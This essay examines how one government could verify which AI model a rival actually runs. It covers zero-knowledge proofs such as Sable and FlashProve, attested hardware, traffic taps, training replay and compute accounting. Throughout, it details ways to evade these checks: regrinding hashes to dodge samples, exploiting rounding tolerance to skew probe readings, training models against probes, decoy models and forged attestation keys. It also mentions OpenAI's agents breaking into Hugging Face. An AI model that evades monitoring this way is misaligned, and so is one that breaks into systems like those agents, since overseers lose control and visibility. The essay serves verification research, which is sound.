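TensorCommitments reveals only the activations that the verifier requests, but the verifier needs the weights to recompute them. Liu's protocol reveals only 32 features per opened position, so it gives weaker evidence about the rest of the state.

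The inspector could open the commitments inside the trusted cluster, where both sides control what leaves. But a cluster that can hold the weights can also recompute whole answers, so spot checks along a path would add little. The commitments would still be useful because they fix the weights and states before the rival learns what the inspector will recompute.

If the rival refuses to let the weights into any shared facility, it has to prove that the opened values satisfy the equations without revealing those values. Anchuri and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof for only the sampled path, which they expect to be faster than proving the whole computation.

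## Proofs and attested hardware that tie the states to the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. A rival could use one to show that its declared weights produced an answer while keeping those weights to itself. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement as

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, r is the sampling seed, y is the answer, and W is the weights, which the server has already fixed with a public commitment. F is the model's whole computation, from reading the prompt to choosing each word.

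A valid proof would rule out a substituted model or an edited copy, because neither has the committed weights. If the rival can't choose the seed r, the proof would also rule out text from a concealed model, since only one answer fits the declared weights and that seed. The statement being proved doesn't include hidden states, so the two sides would have to add them.

### Checking a sum at a random point

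Most of a model's arithmetic consists of sums of products, which Sable checks with a method known as sumcheck. In the three-word model, the weights for "Paris" are (1, 2) and the last hidden state is (2, 1), so the logit is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. The server can prove this in four steps:

1. It treats each pair of numbers as the values of a line at x = 0 and x = 1. The weights give w(x) = 1 + x and the state gives a(x) = 2 − x.
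2. It multiplies the two lines and sends the inspector the result, g(x) = 2 + x − x².
3. The inspector checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 2 = 4.
4. The inspector picks a random x, say 5, and the server replies with w(5) = 6 and a(5) = −3. Their product should equal g(5), and both are −18.

The server must prove that w(5) = 6 matches its commitment to the weights. It justifies a(5) by repeating the procedure on the layer that produced the state, then on each earlier layer, back to the prompt.

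Suppose the server falsely claims a logit of 5. It could send 2 + 2x − x², whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 5, but which gives −13 at x = 5. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, and Sable draws x from about 2¹²⁴ values, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds because each round halves the number of terms. For steps such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the server proves that each input and output appear together in a fixed table.

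A value such as w(5) = 6 reveals one linear equation in the weights, and enough equations would determine them. Zero-knowledge systems mask these values with random numbers, but Sable does not. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. An inspection of a few thousand prompts would stay below that number, but a rival might not accept even a partial leak.

### An integer version of the model

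These proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. If the prime were 7, 4 and 11 would count as the same number, and the server could pass off a logit of 11 as 4. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, so the proof also has to show that no value gets large enough to wrap.

An ordinary server uses floating-point arithmetic, and its results vary with numerical noise, so Solberg converts the model to an integer version that gives only one result for each input. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top word as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on the MMLU exam.

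These differences build up over a long answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of another proof system, FlashProve, none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A rival would therefore have to declare the integer version and generate the inspected answers with it. The inspector would have to retest any probes trained on the original model.

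### What a proof costs

Early proofs of language model inference were very slow. *FlashProve-Next* reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove an inference by Llama 2 13B on an Nvidia A100, while Anchuri and colleagues give about 15 minutes for models up to that size. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Anthropic figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

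Two systems published in November 2026, Sable and FlashProve, are much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) attributes FlashProve to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. All the times below are for a single graphics processor, but the type of processor differs.

| System | Model | Text | Proving time |
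|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | one inference | 803 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s each, in batches of 24 |

Both still need far more computing time than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in its own integer software. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary serving software, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That overhead could ruin a company that proved every answer, but not a state that proves only the inspected ones. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving ten million tokens would cost about $156. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, one processor would take about 25 hours to prove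 them.

A Sable proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and sampling from a seed that depends on a random number from the client. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most likely one after the text so far. A rival could have a concealed model write the rest. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. It does not check random sampling or detect a reply that the server has cut short.

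FlashProve hides the weights, so it is the more realistic choice for a secret model. It doesn't hide the architecture, however. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. FlashProve also works only on mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens at once.

The inspector also has to trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that a slow reference verifier accepts only the statements their security theorem covers. A fast C++ verifier gave the same result as the reference verifier on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Two governments could each write their own verifier, since checking a proof requires no secrets.

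Even a perfect proof doesn't show that the committed weights form a capable model. *FlashProve-Next* cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a model has the architecture of a large one but many of its weights are zero or so simply structured that they do almost nothing. The proof hides the weights, so the inspector wouldn't see this.

### Adding the hidden states to the proof

In the sumcheck example, the server has to justify the value a(5) = −3, which comes from the hidden state (2, 1). An inspector who has received that state can compute a(5) from it. If the rival replaces the second number with zero and sends (2, 0), the line becomes a(x) = 2 − 2x, so a(5) is −8, which doesn't match the proof.

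The same comparison could work for a state in any layer. Sable already commits to every intermediate value, so adding this comparison should take little extra work. The inspector would then know, even without the weights of the first 15 layers, that the reported layer-15 state follows exactly from the committed weights and the prompt.

The rival could reveal even less by proving only the output of the inspector's probe. A probe computes h·u, which is one more sum of products, so the server could send that number with a proof and keep the state h secret. The inspector would have to give the server the direction u, but only after the rival had committed to its weights. Otherwise the rival could train the model to give a harmless reading along u. The rival could still use u to train its next model this way, so the inspector would need new probes for each model.

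### Sampled proofs of ordinary runs

*FlashProve-Next* tries to avoid the integer version. Despite the name, it comes from an independent researcher, Liang Song, and all its measurements are self-reported. The provider serves the model in its normal number format and proves only a sample of the computation:

1. Before serving anyone, the provider commits to the deployed weights, their number format, any hidden prompts and the sampling rule. A one-time setup proof shows that this commitment is well formed.
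2. During each request, the server records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step.
3. When the answer is complete, the server commits to this record and the visible text with a Merkle tree. A hash of the commitment decides which pieces of the computation to check.
4. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each selected piece follows from the committed weights within a rounding tolerance. It also shows that each selected token follows the sampling rule.

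The tolerance depends on the operation and the number format. For example, storing a value in bfloat16 can change it by up to one part in 256. As in the random-path test, each check starts from the server's own recorded values, so rounding errors don't accumulate. In tests on two small models, none of the 392,928 honestly computed pieces fell outside the tolerance, though the largest error reached 99.4% of the limit.

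A different software setting can still make an honest server fail. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, lets some sums use lower precision by default. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 tested results from two operations in Qwen3-0.6B fell outside the tolerance, with errors up to 31 times the limit. An agreement would have to specify such settings before anyone relied on the proofs.

The test easily caught 4-bit and 8-bit weights, because every reduced-precision matrix multiplication far exceeded the tolerance. A lightly fine-tuned copy could pass, because the typical tolerance was 0.4% to 2.9% of a value, depending on the operation.

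Proving is slow even for tiny models. The first complete proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which covered 152 tokens with 315 checks, took 3,878 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the inference. A later version with 153 checks took 450 seconds of proving and 570 in total, about 103 times as long as the inference it covered. For Qwen3-4B, Song ran only six checks, far too few for the full guarantee. The largest test, on a 30-billion-parameter model, covered only single components and revealed their weights.

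### Faults that the samples miss

*FlashProve-Next* claims only that the server has a valid record of running the declared model, not that it used that run to produce the answer. A government could easily compute such a record afterwards.

The default settings also guarantee very little about small faults. According to the paper, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and stay within the allowed tolerance. A rival would need far less than that to falsify an answer. If it replaced the first ten tokens of a 500-token answer with the opening of a refusal, the declared model would probably continue the refusal, and only 2% of the tokens would break the sampling rule.

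The samples might still hit one of those ten tokens. By default, the proof checks 105 generated tokens, and the chance that all of them miss is

0.98¹⁰⁵ ≈ 12%.

But the server can try again by changing a random number in its commitment, which makes the hash select a new sample. After about eight attempts, it should get one that misses all ten tokens. The default sample size of 105 assumes that a cheat may try 2⁶⁴ times. That is enough to catch a provider who falsifies half the tokens, since the chance of escaping in that many tries is about one in two trillion (2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵), but it is not enough to catch a rival who falsifies only a few.

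The inspector can prevent most of these retries by supplying the random seed for the sample after the server has committed. This mode uses only 51 token checks, which would miss the ten tokens 36% of the time. Lowering the threshold for tolerated faults from one half to one tenth raises the default number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6. For a few hundred sensitive answers, checking every token would be safer.

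The rival also contributes a random seed to the sampling of each answer. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly doesn't protect against a server that tries many seeds and keeps the answer the rival prefers. Two governments would therefore need a seed that neither controls.

### Opening the states that the proof hides

*FlashProve-Next* was designed for customers who want to know which model answered them, so it keeps all hidden states and logits secret, along with the number and width of the layers. An inspector would have to ask for an exception to read the hidden states at layer 15.

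The first part is easy because each leaf of the Merkle tree holds one complete value, such as a hidden state, so the server could open the leaf that the inspector wants. Opening it would reveal where the state sits in the model and how many numbers it contains, so the rival would lose some secrecy about its architecture.

An opened state can still be false, so the proof must also check the whole computation that produced it. For the last token of a 500-token text, the layer 15 state depends on about 7,000 combinations of layer and token, each with several operations. A sample of a few hundred operations could easily miss a single false one. The later Qwen3-0.6B run took about three seconds per check, so checking just one operation in each combination might take nearly six hours.

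A rival could also exploit the rounding tolerance by pushing each layer's result slightly towards a harmless probe reading, and 15 small pushes might add up to a large one. An exact proof like Sable's prevents this and covers every layer of a much larger model in minutes. For an inspector who wants hidden states, a full proof of an integer model therefore looks more promising than a sampled proof of the original, provided the full proof also hides the weights.

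### Attested hardware

Some processors can report what software they are running. When such a machine starts, it hashes the software it has loaded. The chip puts this hash, called a measurement, in a report, which it signs with a private key that its manufacturer vouches for. The inspector checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of a program that both sides have approved. The machine encrypts its memory, which is meant to stop even its owner from reading or changing the data while the program runs.

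The approved program could load the weights, hash them and include the hash in the attestation report. This would show which weight file the server loaded, which an ordinary hash can't do. The program could then sign every hidden state it returned, so the inspector would get genuine states from all layers, in the model's normal number format, without seeing the weights.

The protected mode also adds little overhead. *FlashProve-Next* cites measurements on an Nvidia H100 in which it reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

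Model size is a greater limitation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a workshop on verifying AI, says that current systems are typically unsuited to large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. The protection would have to cover all of those processors and the connections between them.

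### Who signs, and who owns the machine

Attestation replaces trust in the rival with trust in whoever designed the chip, built it and manages its keys. If a Chinese server ran on Nvidia processors, an American inspector might believe its attestation reports, but China would have to trust an American company not to have left a way to read the weights. If the server ran on Huawei processors, the inspector would depend on a manufacturer that the Chinese government could order to sign false reports.

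The rival also has the machine in its own building, with as much time and equipment as it wants. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that these systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks that extract secrets or bypass safeguards. If the rival extracted a single signing key, it could use an ordinary computer to forge a report that the approved program was running and to sign any hidden states it liked. The signature would be valid, so the inspector would have no way to detect the forgery.

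A sealed enclosure that records attempts to open it would make the hardware harder to tamper with. Moving the machine to a room that both sides guard would also help, but the inspector could then run a trusted copy there instead. The workshop's participants also discussed open hardware designs and sensors that detect tampering. The workshop account concludes that reports from trusted hardware inside an adversary's data center are unlikely to be enough by themselves against a state.

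Unlike attestation, a cryptographic proof doesn't depend on secure hardware. A rival that owns the machine, alters the chips and reads all the memory still can't prove a false statement unless the mathematics or the checking program is flawed. An inspector who can wait for the proofs should therefore prefer them for the most important answers. Attestation could cover the rest, where it would help catch a rival that is careless or hasn't yet broken the hardware.

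### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues describe a refereed comparison in which a referee finds the first number on which two servers disagree and recomputes only the step that produced it. The method needs no zero-knowledge proof or special hardware, but at least one of the two servers must be honest.

The second server has to be outside the rival's control, because two servers run by the rival could return the same false states and the referee would have no dispute to settle. If the weights are secret, this again requires something like the trusted cluster.

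An inspector with such a cluster can already detect false states, but the referee would help convince others. Suppose the inspector says that the server falsified layer 15, and the rival says that the inspector falsified the copy. A neutral country could act as referee using only the inputs and weights for the one disputed step. It wouldn't have to know in advance which government to believe, as long as one of them computed honestly. This would also protect an honest rival from an invented accusation.

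Both sides would have to use the same committed weights and get identical results from honest runs. *FlashProve-Next* notes that Verde, another refereed system, relies on reproducible operations that slow 32-bit inference on one processor by 58–98%. That slowdown would hardly matter in a dispute between two governments over a single answer.

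## Whether the declared model is the one the rival uses

A rival can pass every test described so far without falsifying anything if the model it declares is a decoy. For example, the country's military planners may have already replaced the declared model with a newer one. The declared model's hidden states would still match the trusted copy, its text would still follow from the agreed seed, and the inspector's probes would still read it correctly.

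### The missing premise

The inspector's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The hidden states came from the weights with the declared hash.
2. The rival uses those weights for the work that the agreement covers.
3. Therefore, what the inspector learned from the states applies to the model the rival relies on.

Tests of the returned states can support the claim that the server ran the declared model, but not the claim that the rival uses that model for its actual work. A server that honestly runs the declared model returns the same states whether or not the rival has a second model elsewhere, so a perfect match is equally likely in both cases. An inspector who thought there was a 30% chance that the declared model was a decoy should still think so after a million perfect matches.

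The same gap can appear in companies that aren't trying to deceive anyone. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, although severe risks may arise while a company uses earlier versions internally. Apollo argues that testing just before release could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

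Comparing the inspected model with the public API doesn't establish the second premise either. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products would miss disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research that run on private systems.

They divide verification into four tasks. The inspector has to confirm how the rival produced its declared models and outputs, confirm the test results for those models, account for all use of the known data centres, and rule out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Reading hidden states helps with the second task, but catching a decoy depends mainly on the last two.

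### Recording production traffic

The most direct evidence would be a record of what the rival's data centres do all day. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to create this record without showing it to the inspector:

1. The rival groups its chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred. Each pod can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
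2. On each cable, a device called a network tap hashes the passing traffic and sends out only the hashes. Both governments store these, and the rival also keeps the traffic itself.
3. The rival writes a manifest that says which hashes belong to which prompts, answers and file transfers.
4. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the rival enters the matching traffic into a guarded set of computers inside its own facility.
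5. Those computers check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the prompt on the declared weights, and compare the result with the recorded answer.

The guarded computers form at least three separate clusters, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, so the two governments don't need to trust the same chip.

The rival also has to log what an exact rerun requires, including the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes during operation.

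If the planners' answers came from an undeclared model on a monitored pod, rerunning the declared weights would produce different text. The rival can't substitute another conversation, because the hashes already commit it to the original, and it fails the check if it can't produce the traffic.

But the rival could disguise the answers as something else, such as a file transfer. Cankaya wants the traffic entering a pod to explain everything that leaves it, but he asks readers how feasible this is, since much of the traffic has nothing to do with running or training models.

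The rival could also bypass the cables and send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that holding such leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit would prevent pods from training a model together, but at four bytes per token, a leak of one kilobit per second could still carry 2.7 million tokens a day, which is plenty for a planning staff.

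A rival might also use an undeclared model so rarely that the inspector's samples are likely to miss it. According to the draft, 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of requests went to an undeclared model. In data centres that answer a billion requests a day, that is up to a million requests a day. If the planners send 5,000 requests a day to an undeclared model, the inspector needs about 600,000 checks for a 95% chance of sampling at least one, which would take 100 days at 6,000 checks a day. Concentrating on the defence ministry's pods would be quicker, if the inspector knows which ones they are.

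Engineers have tested some of the parts. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of Qwen3-4B, and Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices to tap and record traffic in Frankfurt. The full system is still a proposal, and the draft describes its section on threats as under-developed. The draft also leaves open how the two governments would tell a software fault from a violation, so a rival could blame a violation on a fault.

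### Replaying part of the training run

A training record can show where the declared weights came from. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. Each checkpoint is computed from the previous one, using the next batch of training data and the training code.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 2, and each training step moves it a fifth of the remaining distance to 5. The checkpoints should be 2, 2.6 and 3.08. If the rival's record has 2, 2.6 and 4, an inspector who reruns the second step gets 3.08 and finds that the 4 is false.

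During the training of a real model, the rival would give the inspector hashes that commit it to the code, the starting weights, the order of the data and each checkpoint. The rival would keep the data, and the inspector would choose which segments of training to rerun in a trusted cluster. One example rule in Cankaya's draft requires countries to commit to every checkpoint and the training data used between checkpoints.

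Evidence of how the declared model was trained would expose a decoy that the rival had made with little computation, for example by shrinking another model and inventing a training history for it. It would also show roughly how much computation went into the declared model. But the rival could declare last year's model, which has a real training history, and even a perfect record of that training wouldn't show whether the model was still in use.

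The record can also be false in places. If a run has 1,000 segments and the rival swaps in weights from elsewhere during one of them, rerunning 100 segments at random has only a 10% chance of including that one. The inspector could start with the segments in which the weights changed most, but the rival could spread the change over many segments. The rival could also design data and code that reproduce a false result when the inspector reruns them. Baker and colleagues list tests for this kind of deception among the open research problems.

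The commitments are most useful if the rival makes them during training, so a model finished before the agreement would have a weaker record or none. Monitoring training with network taps is also harder than monitoring answers, because the inspector would need either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster links between chips. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Cankaya reports a trial of such a check between governments.

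### Accounting for every chip-hour

The inspector could instead try to show that the known data centres had no spare capacity for an undeclared model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the inspector verifies the entries, and the data centre argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over 90 days, they provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the inspector verifies 20.5 million of these, 1.1 million remain unverified, or about 5%. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Even 3,000 chips running for 60 days would use 4.3 million chip-hours, so the unverified chip-hours are too few for a training run of that size.

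Running a finished model takes far less compute. A model with a trillion parameters fits in the memory of 25 chips, and running those chips for 90 days uses 54,000 chip-hours. The unverified remainder is about 20 times that. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within the margins of error of this kind of accounting, and they limit their claims to large-scale use.

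The rival would hold the registry, so the inspector needs an independent estimate of the total. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors such as power meters and rerunning selected entries. A rival could still free up capacity by exaggerating how long its declared work took. If efficient software needs 14 million chip-hours for a job and the rival records 20 million, it has six million left for undeclared work. To detect this, the inspector needs to know how fast the job could have run on those chips and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list both estimates as open problems.

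Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be fast enough for text but not for training across groups. This would make it harder to train a concealed model but would not prevent the rival from running one.

A memory check comes closer to ruling out a second model, because a model's weights have to be stored somewhere. The inspector fills all free memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces under a strict time limit. A server's own memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. If the server returns every piece in time, it had no room for another model while the test ran.

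Cankaya says that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet used network timing to tell one server's memory from another's. Filling a pod's main memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours. The rival could load the concealed model after the test, so the inspector would have to repeat the test at unpredictable times. The draft only briefly covers accounting for computing use as a whole and refers to work that others have not yet published.

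### An undeclared data centre

Traffic records, training records and compute accounts cover only the computers the inspector knows about. One reader of the working draft objected that its system fails if a government and its companies can secretly build data centres, so the two sides would at least need a chip-tracking method they both trust. Cankaya agreed, replying that the draft leaves out this very important problem and that he thinks the solutions are more political than technical.

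The best argument for keeping the records anyway is that a hidden model would be hard to train. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many skilled people. If the inspector can account for the known data centres, the rival has to duplicate all of this in secret.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and it is becoming easier to train a model across many small sites. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave.

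*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is fairly optimistic about this approach. It concludes that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. It assumes that spreading training across scattered sites will reduce efficiency only slightly and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. The writers expect satellite images and intelligence to show the broad shape of a country's investment in chips and power, but not what a particular computer is doing. To check that, they propose special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

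The best argument against relying on the records is that the rival may only need to hide that it is running the model, not that it trained it, because it could have trained the model before the agreement or made it by lightly fine-tuning the declared one. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive, and four ordinary servers with eight chips each could run it. If the country has a million chips, inspectors would have to notice about 30 missing.

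Baker and colleagues note that a rival would choose whichever kind of cheating the inspector is least likely to detect. If monitoring catches 99% of violations in known data centres but only 10% of those in hidden ones, a rival who can build a hidden data centre faces a 10% risk of being caught, and more replays at the known sites won't raise that risk.

The importance of this objection depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A few dozen chips may be enough to draft war plans or look for flaws in an enemy's software, and production records give little assurance against that. Training a new frontier model or running millions of agents at once takes far more equipment. The records would be useful against violations on that scale because the rival would have to hide a large industrial project.

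### People who would know

Employees usually know which model they use at work. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These methods need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it that year is about 87% if 200 people know and about 10% if ten do. A concealed training project, which more people would know about, is therefore much more likely to leak than a few servers in a military basement. The yearly chance may be far below 1% for people who fear their government.

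A foreign inspector could learn more by working alongside the staff. AI companies have begun to allow similar access at home. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

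OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

An evaluator with that much access could ask engineers which model they use and inspect the systems that run it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. The claim "our planners use the model with this hash" would suit that approach.

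However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the arrangements are voluntary and that the companies have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. It also notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A rival government would have little reason to accept the findings of evaluators the inspected company had chosen and paid. No government has offered a rival's experts this kind of access to its military systems.

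### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are not yet negotiating records like these. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that the two sides announced no major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump also told a regional summit there that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI.

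Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a way to report incidents, but not comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

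The Shenzhen meeting produced one commitment on military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). To check that promise, each government would have to find out which AI systems the other's armed forces use, and declaring a decoy model would hide this.
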